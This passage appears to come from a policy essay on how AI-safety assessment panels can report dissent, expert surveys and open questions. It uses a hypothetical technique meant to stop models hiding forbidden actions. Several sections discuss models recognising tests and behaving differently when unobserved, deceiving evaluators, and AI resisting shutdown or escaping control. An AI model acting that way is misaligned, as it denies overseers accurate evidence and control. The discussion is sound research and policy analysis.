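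Losing the evidence could be even worse for a dissenting evaluator. If METR disagrees with a developer and the reasons are missing, readers have only one organisation's word against another's, whereas agreement would at least give them two organisations that reached the same view. The developer can cite evidence that nobody else can see, and the evaluator can't answer in public.

### What dissent does to trust

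Assessment bodies have some reason to worry about publishing dissent. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a US survey experiment that varied how much scientists appeared to agree about an environmental problem. Even a modest amount of dissent reduced support for action.

News coverage can make a small minority look much larger. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, even though climate scientists were far from evenly split.

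Disagreement also seems to reduce trust more than other kinds of uncertainty do. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) compared experiments on different types of uncertainty. Error ranges and probabilities usually did no harm, and sometimes made people trust the science more. Disagreement among scientists had negative effects most consistently.

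This gives a panel an incentive to disguise its disagreements. The 20 experts on Technique T could publish "50%, give or take 30 points", which looks like an ordinary margin of error. If the review's pattern holds for AI, readers would probably trust that range more than a statement that eight experts say 80% and seven say 20%, even though the range hides the split.

These studies mainly concern the general public, and a minister with expert advisers may react differently. They also don't show that people are wrong to lose trust. A reader who becomes less sure has understood the panel correctly if its experts really are split, but has probably overreacted if nearly all scientists agree and only one dissents.

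A panel can suppress a minority that has good evidence, as the public Iraq paper nearly did, or give a weak minority so much prominence that readers think the field is divided. Avoiding one error makes the other more likely. Printing every objection protects a future dissenter like the State Department bureau, but it also protects any crank who gets a seat. If the panel prints only the objections that impress the majority, it will tend to lose the dissents that matter most, which are the ones the majority has failed to appreciate.

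The right balance depends partly on how much harm each error would do. If a government ignores sound doubts about T, developers may release models that hide forbidden actions, and if it takes unsound doubts too seriously, they may spend months on unnecessary tests. The delay is usually easier to reverse, although it could also be harmful if T is safer than what developers would use in the meantime.

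### Writing a dissent that readers can use

A panel can publish a minority view without first deciding whether it is right. It can require the dissenters to give readers enough information to judge the view for themselves, starting with how many dissenters there are.

A lone dissent is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Suppose each of 20 experts independently has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct finding. At least one would dissent from about 64% of correct findings, while seven or more would dissent from only about one in 30,000. Real experts share teachers, data and fashions, so they often make the same mistakes, and large mistaken minorities are much more common than this calculation suggests. Even so, seven dissenters are much stronger evidence of a problem than one.

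Counting dissenters isn't enough, because a small group can know something the others don't. In 2002 most of the agencies backed the centrifuge theory, but the Energy Department, which had the centrifuge specialists, disagreed. Dissenters should therefore give their reasons and say which piece of evidence they interpret differently. An objection to the impression a whole report creates, like the one from Ireland's nominee, may be fair, but no experiment could settle it.

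Dissenters should also state what evidence would change their minds. METR made a similar request when it recommended that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that Anthropic's conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. A dissenter who can't think of any such evidence may be disagreeing about values, such as how much risk is acceptable. That is a legitimate disagreement, but more research probably won't end it.

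Finally, the dissent should appear beside the finding it disputes, in both the summary and the full text. The rules of the AI Safety Report allow dissent to be put in an appendix, where readers are least likely to find it.

If the panel's main finding were that T is "about as likely as not" to work on the next generation of models, the seven sceptics might write:

"Seven of the panel's 20 members reject this finding and put the chance at 20%. We accept the forty studies of T on current models. But six of those studies recorded whether the model had recognised the test, and in those six, T failed four times as often when the model had not recognised it. We expect more capable models to recognise nearly every test, so good test results will be weak evidence of how those models behave in ordinary use. We would raise our estimate to at least 60% if T met the panel's target on a more capable model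 that could not recognise the test. Two of us are developing a rival to T."

The last sentence may be embarrassing, but readers would want to know. They might give those two members' opinions less weight, but they could check the result of the six studies just as easily no matter who pointed it out.

The eight optimists reject the main finding too, so they need a note of their own:

"Eight members put the chance at 80%. All six of those studies used an early version of T with a known fault, which its designers have since corrected. We would lower our estimate below 50% if the same pattern appeared in the current version."

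Anyone who reads both notes can see that the two camps disagree about whether the correction worked. The government could ask somebody to repeat the six studies with the current version of T, without waiting for the next generation of models.

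## What do surveys of experts add?

Experts who write a minority note have to organise themselves and agree on its wording. A survey takes them much less effort because each expert answers alone. The organisers can then publish how many experts gave each answer.

Organisers often emphasise an average, which can hide a split. On the Technique T panel, eight experts said 80%, five said 50% and seven said 20%. The panel's mean and median are nearly the same as those of a panel whose 20 members all say 50%, but the two panels differ sharply on other measures.

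| | Split panel | Unsure panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 51.5% | 50% |
| Median | 50% | 50% |
| Middle half of the answers | 20–80% | 50% |
| Experts within 10 points of the mean | 5 | 20 |
| Share of total variance due to disagreement | 27% | 0% |

The range of the middle half is easy to report and enough to tell these panels apart. The last row takes more work. If an expert gives probability p to a yes-or-no question, the variance is p(1 − p). This measures the expert's uncertainty, which peaks at 50% and falls to zero when the expert is certain. It averages about 0.18 on the split panel. The variance of the experts' estimates around their mean is about 0.07. The two add up to 0.25, the variance of the panel's average forecast, and disagreement makes up 27% of it. The unsure panel's total is also 0.25, but none of it comes from disagreement.

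The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, has made a similar calculation for AI. Since 2025 it has repeatedly surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent forecasting records. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts' individual uncertainty and the disagreement between them each made up about half of the total variation. A report that described only the uncertainty or only the disagreement would therefore omit about half of the variation.

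### What the surveys asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now three years old. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conducted it in October 2023 for the research organisation AI Impacts, surveying 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

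Newer surveys cover more specific outcomes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about deadly catastrophes and smaller harms, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

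| Survey | Outcome | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities, by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
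| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |

These answers range from 2% to 62%, and much of the difference comes from which outcomes respondents were asked about. The last two rows describe the same panel in the same month. Someone could alarm a minister by quoting the 62% or reassure them by quoting the 2%.

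The difference in outcomes doesn't fully explain the difference in estimates, though. The institute's experts thought that if a harmful event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, this implies very roughly a 15% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, even though their outcome had a far higher death threshold and slightly less time to occur. Part of the gap may come from comparing a mean with a median, or from the "comparable harm", which included damage to democracy. But the two panels may also have different views.

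Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9–26.4% for their average of 21.5%. This interval describes how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of expert opinion. The equivalent interval for the split panel on T is about 39–64%, and 15 of the 20 experts gave estimates outside it. If 2,000 experts were split in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 50–53%, even though they disagreed just as much.

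Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. AI Impacts gave some researchers a narrower version of its extinction question, about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, even though a catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that a difference between 5% and 10% means little.

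AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey describes a much larger effect, found in a study by other researchers. Some participants saw examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated extinction risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of participants who answered the usual way. AI Impacts knows of no other study that has found this effect, and points out that answers given this way may be no more reliable than the usual ones.

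### Will safety methods be enough?

Surveys seldom ask whether particular safety methods will work. Saeri and colleagues come closest by asking experts about each risk twice, once assuming that organisations carry on as they are and once assuming that they adopt "pragmatic mitigations". Without the mitigations, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, they still gave all 24 more than a 5% chance, but only five more than 10%, including dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

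So the experts expected mitigation to reduce the danger but not remove it. Their answers don't show which measures they expected to help, because the scenario combined many. An expert with no faith in alignment techniques, for example, might have been counting on better regulation.

Surveys of alignment researchers cover the methods more directly, but their samples are smaller and less representative. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Respondents tended to doubt that current work was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human level.

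In July 2026 the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) polled 15 alignment researchers and then put the same statements to readers of an online forum. One statement was that safety benchmarks will become useless, meaning their results will no longer be evidence of how models behave outside tests. In a comment on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a reader objected that their answer could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how many benchmarks had to fail, and how badly. A survey on T would have the same problem if its only question were whether T "works".

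### Why the experts disagree

Some researchers have tried to find out why experts disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 participants with opposing views worked together to identify what divided them. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a nearly permanent collapse, such as a population that stayed below one million for a million years.

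Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by about one point, or 5%.

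The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and how complete it would be. A survey that asked only about existential catastrophe by 2100 would not have shown this.

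In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested a simpler explanation, that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running.

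People who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity could therefore account for about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). This matches the earlier 5% figure only by coincidence, because the two measure different things, but neither study explained most of the gap.

Even that 5% may not be due to knowledge. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, and the safety researchers in the sample were both familiar with the concepts and worried. Field also asked participants to read one of four short texts, including a vivid account of near-term danger and a news article that didn't mention human extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of them, but only 87 participants got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed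 a modest effect. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, which is possible, but the evidence is weak.

### Disagreement within scenarios

Economists' forecasts show more clearly what one dispute is about. In the exercise that the United Nations panel cites, most of the disagreement was about what would happen to the economy within a given scenario for AI progress, and little was about which scenario was likely. According to beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

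The organisers could use the same method on T by asking each expert about two scenarios, one in which the next generation of models can recognise tests and one in which it can't. An optimist and a sceptic might both give T a 10% chance in the first scenario and 90% in the second. The optimist could still reach 80% overall by thinking the first scenario unlikely, and the sceptic 20% by thinking it likely. Their dispute would then be about whether the models can recognise tests, and they would agree about T once they knew which scenario had come true.

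The optimist might instead say 80% in both scenarios and the sceptic 20% in both. Learning whether the new models recognise tests would then not narrow their disagreement. The economists were closer to this second case, so seeing how fast AI progresses probably won't end their dispute by itself.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published by the UK government, uses both forecasts and scenarios. Bengio writes in the foreword that they are meant to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. The executive summary describes three paths to 2030 and gives a possible cause for two of them: a shortage of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. A minister can watch for both, but the summary doesn't include expert estimates of how likely each path is.

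It is hard to word a question that asks for those probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the institute's expert panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description of what had happened. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would have given the same answer as one who thought there was a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

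A standing panel lets researchers ask the same people the same question again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first time its panel did this, with a question about AI's impact by 2040. If the *International AI Safety Report* had used such a panel for loss of control, readers would know whether its change from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" reflected a change in anyone's opinion.

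### Who answers

The choice of experts can affect a survey's results more than what those experts know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. That is ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since then may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also more likely to be worried about it.

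Selection can affect surveys of professionals in the same way. AI Impacts got answers from 15% of the people it contacted, and half of those respondents gave extinction a chance of 5% or more. On its own, this establishes that view for only about 7.5% of everyone contacted, because the 85% who did not answer could all be sceptics.

AI Impacts has good evidence that its respondents weren't mainly people already worried about AI. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, it paid respondents about $50, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little thought to the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median risk estimate, 5%, as everyone else. Field's survey had fewer safeguards against this bias, and most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded it.

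It is also unclear who should count as an expert on AI risk. Many machine-learning researchers don't know the main concepts in AI safety, while the safety researchers in Field's survey knew slightly less about machine learning than the other respondents. Superforecasters may know less than either group but have a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. Organisers can also skew a panel through their choice of members. A CaML member accepted, in the comments on the group's *What is the alignment community thinking*, that its panel leaned towards people concerned with risks of extreme suffering. Publishing each group's answers separately is usually better than deciding which group counts as the experts.

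A similar problem arises when experts work for AI developers. Saeri and colleagues note that some of their experts may work for organisations with a commercial interest in AI, but they collected the answers anonymously and published only totals. Anonymity lets employees contradict their employer safely, but it also prevents readers from discounting the answers of people with something to gain. Publishing a separate total for developers' employees would solve most of this problem, as long as the group is large enough that individuals can't be identified.

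The evidence so far doesn't suggest that industry researchers are much less worried than academics. AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in both groups. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 and 3.27 on a five-point scale. Safety researchers agreed far less, averaging 1.57, but they may also have an interest in the answer, since their careers depend on people taking the risks seriously.

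### Is a vote evidence that a technique works?

Agreement among a large majority of well-informed experts is some evidence that they are right, because they have studied data that most readers haven't. The more independently they reached their views, the stronger this evidence is. Experts' errors are usually correlated to some degree. If the errors of 20 experts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average of their estimates is only about as accurate as that of two independent experts.

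*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 extinction question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from much of the same text and may be repeating the same opinions, so their agreement doesn't show that they know the risk better than people do.

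Experts can also be wrong when they agree. The United Nations panel writes that AI development is outpacing earlier expert assessments, and AI Impacts warns that its respondents' forecasts vary so much that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. A survey can still correct false claims about what experts think. Before such surveys, people could say that nobody working on AI was worried about extinction. AI Impacts showed that this was untrue, whether or not the worried researchers were right.

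For T, the count of eight, five and seven shows a government that most of the panel isn't persuaded by the forty studies, but it adds nothing to the studies themselves. If the developer cited both the forty favourable studies and the support of eight experts to a regulator, it would be counting much of the same evidence twice, because those experts formed their opinion by reading the studies.

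## What makes a list of open questions useful?

A survey can count opinions about Technique T, but showing which opinion is right takes new evidence. Assessment bodies therefore also list open questions. Such a list is useful only if an answer would change someone's mind. A good entry states what experts dispute, which view each possible answer would favour, what study would produce the answer, and how soon someone needs it.

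### Three lists

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues include a short passage on evidence gaps near the end of each topic. For loss of control, the gaps include a lack of detailed threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about) and the question of whether today's trends lead to loss of control. Experts genuinely disagree on that question, and a yes would support those who are worried. But the passage doesn't propose a study to answer it or give a date by which it should be answered.

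Another entry is about how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory safeguards are justified. This combines two questions. Scientists can try to estimate the likelihood, but how much risk justifies a legal duty is a political choice that experiments can't settle. If a list puts both questions under "evidence gaps", a government might wait for scientists to make a decision that the government should make itself.

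The passage on technical safeguards opens with "More evidence is needed", meaning evidence that would help researchers understand the limitations of existing approaches. That is hard to dispute, but too general to help anyone choose an experiment. The passage on open-weight models is much better. It raises the question of whether technical measures can prevent misuse in the real world, and gives evidence on both sides. OpenAI deliberately retrained its own open-weight models for harmful uses and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Other researchers have shown that attackers can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. An obvious next step would be for outsiders to attack a protected model with a realistic budget, though the passage doesn't specify how long the model should withstand the attack.

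The United Nations panel gives seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions: productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse, environmental costs, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and AI's effects on individuals and societies. The examples do not include whether alignment techniques work, even though the panel lists three "unsolved problems" elsewhere in the same report: ensuring that AI agents behave as intended, do not deceive evaluators, and remain controllable as they become more capable.

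This may not be an oversight. The seven areas are only examples, and the panel may be quite confident that nobody has solved those problems, so they wouldn't count as gaps in its evidence. But a government deciding whether to accept a particular technique still needs to know what would show that the technique works. The panel plans to publish briefs on pressing issues. It has not yet named alignment as a topic, but it leaves room for others.

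The panel's best entry is on whether the time and money that AI saves on particular tasks will add up to productivity gains for the whole economy. The panel explains that forecasts differ because they assume different things about how fast people will adopt AI and how much new work it will create. It also notes that economists are bad at measuring AI's contribution to new goods and services.

In the Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann turn gaps into research priorities, and they open most topics with a summary of recent developments, advantages and challenges. Their entry on interpretability is clearly more useful than the Safety Report's mention of "significant debate". They write that it is unclear whether new techniques for studying a model's internals are competitive with simpler methods, and that the main goal should be to find out whether the new ones have practical advantages.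 Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of tool the same task and comparing the results.

They also give a rare indication of urgency, writing in July 2026 that improving tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical "on the timescale of several months". A government that took half a year to fund the work might already be late. They call for agreed risk thresholds and "operationalizable red lines", meaning limits precise enough to check whether a model has crossed them, but they don't propose any numbers.

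| Entry | What is in dispute? | Which view would each answer favour? | What study would answer it? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will today's capabilities scale up to loss of control? (Bengio and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What are the limitations of technical safeguards? (Bengio and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Do protections for open-weight models work in the real world? (Bengio and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
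| Will productivity gains add up across the economy? (United Nations) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| How far does AI raise the risk of biological attacks? (United Nations) | Partly | No | No | No |
| Do new interpretability tools beat simpler ones? (Casper and Mindermann) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How can tests of dangerous capabilities improve? (Casper and Mindermann) | No | No | Partly | Several months |

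The dates are the weakest part of all three lists. Marking every entry down for this would be unfair, because some research has no deadline and some has no opposing camps. For example, Casper and Mindermann want quick, broad searches for risks that developers don't know about, and nobody can say in advance which view the results would support. The four tests suit questions that divide experts, as most of the questions about alignment techniques do.

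### An open question about Technique T

A statement such as "More research is needed on T" would let the panel's eight optimists keep expecting good results and its seven sceptics keep expecting bad ones, and both camps could explain away whatever the research found.

The panel could do much better, because the two camps' notes have already shown what divides them: whether T's designers have corrected the fault in the early version. The panel might write:

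"Does the current version of T still fail more often when a model has not recognised the test? An independent team should run at least 2,000 tests that the model recognises and 2,000 that it does not. We will treat the fault as still present if the failure rate is at least twice as high in the unrecognised tests. We need the result by 1 May, a month before the developer chooses the training method for its next model."

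The number of tests matters because a small study may not distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose T fails in 1% of recognised tests and 4% of unrecognised ones. With 200 tests of each kind, the team would expect two failures in the recognised tests and eight in the unrecognised ones, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. With 2,000 of each, it would expect 20 and 80, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. If an entry specified only "a study", researchers could run the small one, and both camps could then reasonably ignore the result.

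The camps also have to agree on how to tell whether a model has recognised a test. If the sceptics share METR's doubts about relying on what a model writes down, they should say so before the tests, while the team can still change its method.

Each camp then writes down what it would believe after either result:

| Result | Optimists (now at 80%) | Sceptics (now at 20%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault has gone | 84% | 40% | 44 points |
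| The fault is still present | 40% | 15% | 25 points |

A camp's estimate is consistent only if it equals the average of the estimates it might hold after the study, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. The optimists give a 90% chance that the fault has gone, so their estimate should be 90% of 84 plus 10% of 40, which is about 80. The sceptics give it a 20% chance, so theirs should be 20% of 40 plus 80% of 15, which is 20. A camp would contradict itself if it promised to lower its estimate after a bad result but not to raise it after a good one, unless it were certain of the good result.

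The sceptics' estimate would rise only to 40% because they doubt that results from tests on current models will carry over. Even so, the 60-point gap would shrink whatever the result. If each camp had written the same number in both rows, the panel would have learned that the study couldn't help settle this dispute before anyone spent money on it.

### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists in other fields use a procedure called adversarial collaboration to get rivals to agree on a test. The two sides look for a question on which their theories predict different results, and design an experiment together. Before collecting data, they publish their predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how they will interpret each outcome. People who favour neither theory usually run the experiment, and each side can comment on the results.

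One of the largest examples, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), compared two explanations of how brain activity gives rise to experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network of neurons to influence itself, and the network probably lies mainly at the back of the brain. According to workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is especially important.

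Integrated information theory predicts that when someone looks at a face on a screen for a second and a half, the back of the brain will be active for as long as the face is visible. Workspace theory instead predicts a short burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the face appears and another when it vanishes. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues set out these and other contrasting predictions in advance in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023).

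Neutral teams then showed pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people. They recorded brain activity in three ways, including through electrodes inside the skulls of 34 participants. To avoid adjusting their methods to suit the results, they refined the analysis on a third of the sample before applying it to the rest.

Both theories failed an important test. At the back of the brain, the teams found activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown, as integrated information theory predicts, but not the sustained synchrony between regions that it also predicts. At the front, many electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but in the planned analysis none of the 655 showed the pair of bursts that workspace theory predicts. The same analysis did find such pairs elsewhere in the brain, so the method could detect them. The evidence against integrated information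 theory was less clear, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the synchrony should have appeared.

This did not end the argument. Ferrante and colleagues published three separate discussions, one from the neutral researchers and one from each camp. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on measuring consciousness, the neutral researchers declined to give a verdict and the proponents of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. The experiment tested claims about where and when brain activity should occur. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that theorists on both sides could revise those claims and keep the mathematical or computational core of their theory.

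Each side often keeps most of its view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had taken part in such projects. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Scientists rarely abandoned their original theory. The two groups in the collaboration on AI risk forecasts also barely changed their forecasts.

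The procedure can still be worth the trouble. Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018), in *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory*, ran four experiments with supporters of three rival theories of short-term mental storage. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, a review by proponents of one theory in that field, says one strength of such projects is that researchers have to study their rivals' models in depth. For a government, the greatest benefit is probably that a failed prediction stays on the record, where anyone can compare it with what its supporters say afterwards.

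Organisers can also limit arguments about how much a failed prediction counts. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes another consciousness project, in which the theorists register all their predictions and the organisers compare the theories using a statistical method chosen in advance. The table of estimates for T is a simpler way to do something similar. If the fault turned out to be still present and the optimists stayed at 80%, they would have to explain why they had written 40% for that case.

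### Questions that present systems cannot answer

The experiment on T would use existing models, but the government asked about the next generation. That question will become testable as soon as a developer has trained such a model, so the list needs to give a date or event for it. The event should probably come before public release. Casper and Mindermann note that developers first use their most capable models internally, without external oversight. A company may therefore already be relying on T by the time it releases the model.

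It is harder to test whether people could control systems far more capable than themselves. Researchers can use stand-ins, such as a weak AI system overseeing a stronger one, or measure whether AI systems have abilities that loss of control would require, such as copying themselves or resisting shutdown. But experts could accept all the results and still disagree about whether they apply to much more capable systems. Casper and Mindermann describe assessing the risk of loss of control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

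Some questions are also easier to settle one way than the other. One clear failure refutes the claim that T never fails, but no number of successful tests can prove it. If T passed 4,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

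When no experiment is available, the two sides can still work on their arguments. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen, 2026) proposes that opponents first agree on what would count as progress, and have a publishable result only once they achieve it. The proposal grew out of a dispute in the philosophy and foundations of physics, which the collaborators describe in *Realism about the external world* (2026). They acknowledge that it can be much harder to persuade theorists to give up their theories without an experiment. For T, progress might mean that both camps agree on which single assumption about future models accounts for most of their disagreement.

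A report should mark such questions differently from ordinary gaps in the evidence. "Insufficient evidence" suggests that more evidence is on its way. The panel on T could instead write:

"Will T work on models that are better than any human expert at hiding their mistakes? We cannot test this yet because no such model exists. In the closest available test, a weak AI oversees a stronger one. Six of our 20 members expect its results to carry over to such models, and 14 do not. We will reconsider this entry when evaluators find a model that can reliably hide its mistakes from experts."

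Optimists and sceptics could both call a question untestable to avoid a result they fear. The panel should use that label only if members of both camps agree that no available experiment would change their estimates, and it should check again in each new report, since a better test may have appeared.

A government that reads "insufficient evidence" may reasonably fund a study and wait for the result. If it reads "we cannot test this on present systems", it knows that the decisive experiment requires the system it is worried about, so it may have to decide without the result whether to let anyone build that system.

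## Does "no consensus" leave each developer free to believe what suits it?

Developers also have to decide without the result, and they have more to gain from one of the answers. A company that wants to use Technique T in its next model can open the panel's report and find eight experts who put the chance of success at 80%. The worry about an honest finding of "no consensus" is that this may be all the company needs. The argument goes like this:

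1. The panel reports several views of T and endorses none of them.
2. One of those views favours going ahead.
3. Each developer gains by going ahead, especially if a rival might do so first.
4. Each developer therefore adopts the favourable view and can cite an expert for it.

All the developers then use T, although 12 of the 20 experts give it at most an even chance. The developers don't have to lie, because everything they quote from the report is true.

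The move from step 3 to step 4 is the least certain, because it assumes that a company's beliefs follow its interests. But simple arithmetic suggests that developers could reach the same outcome without any bias.

### How sure does a developer have to be?

Suppose a developer gains $1 billion if it uses T and T works, and loses $3 billion if T fails. If p is the chance that T works, using T makes money on average when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 3, or when p is above 75%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The eight optimists put p at 80%, which is above the threshold.

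Most of the damage from a model that hides forbidden actions would probably fall on people outside the company. If the loss to everyone is 50 and the gain is still 1, the threshold rises to 50/51, or about 98%, and none of the 20 experts is that confident.

| Chance that T works | Experts | Average result for the developer | Average result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | +0.2 | −9.2 |
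| 50% | 5 | −1.0 | −24.5 |
| 20% | 7 | −2.2 | −39.8 |

The same report therefore leaves open whether a developer should go ahead, but a government with these figures can decide against it without knowing which camp is right. Even on the optimists' view, the expected harm to society outweighs the expected benefit.

This reasoning does need an estimate of the stakes, which the panel hasn't given. If a working T brought society benefits of more than 12.5, the optimists' estimate would favour going ahead, and the government would again have to choose between the experts. The experts' disagreement affects the decision only when the threshold lies between their estimates.

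A developer making its own private decision also can't reach the 75% it needs through a fair reading of the report, unless it has good evidence of its own. Giving all 20 experts equal weight would put it at 51.5%. If it counted only the optimists and the sceptics, it would have to give the optimists about 92% of the weight to reach 75%.

Suppose instead that a developer that waits will lose 1, because a rival will use T and take some of its customers. Going ahead then only has to be better than losing 1, so the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. The plain average of the 20 estimates is high enough, so a developer with no bias and no favourite expert would go ahead, and so would each of its rivals by the same reasoning. The numbers are invented and the average only just meets the threshold, but the example shows that correcting every self-serving belief in the industry might not change what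 companies do.

### One mistaken developer is enough

Good intentions don't solve the problem either. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. It assumes that each member acts only if they judge the step good for everyone, and that their errors are independent and as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If the step is harmful, a single member who wrongly judges it good can cause the harm, and a bigger group is more likely to contain such a member.

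If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly trusting T, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose that T doesn't work and that there are five developers:

| Chance that each developer wrongly trusts T | At least one of the five does | At least three of the five do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 35% | 88% | 24% |

If five companies each have a one-in-five chance of error, the chance of a bad outcome is two in three, even though one in five might sound tolerable for a single company. The last column shows how often T would go ahead by mistake if the five companies followed a majority vote.

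Developers' errors, like experts', aren't independent. If all five developers always judged alike, the 67% would fall back to 20%, but in the bad cases all five would be using T at once. If they judged alike half the time and independently the other half, the figure would be about 44%.

A report of "no consensus" probably makes developers' judgements more independent, because it leaves each one to make up its own mind. A clear finding would move them towards the same view. That helps if the finding is right, but if it is wrong, they may all be relying on it.

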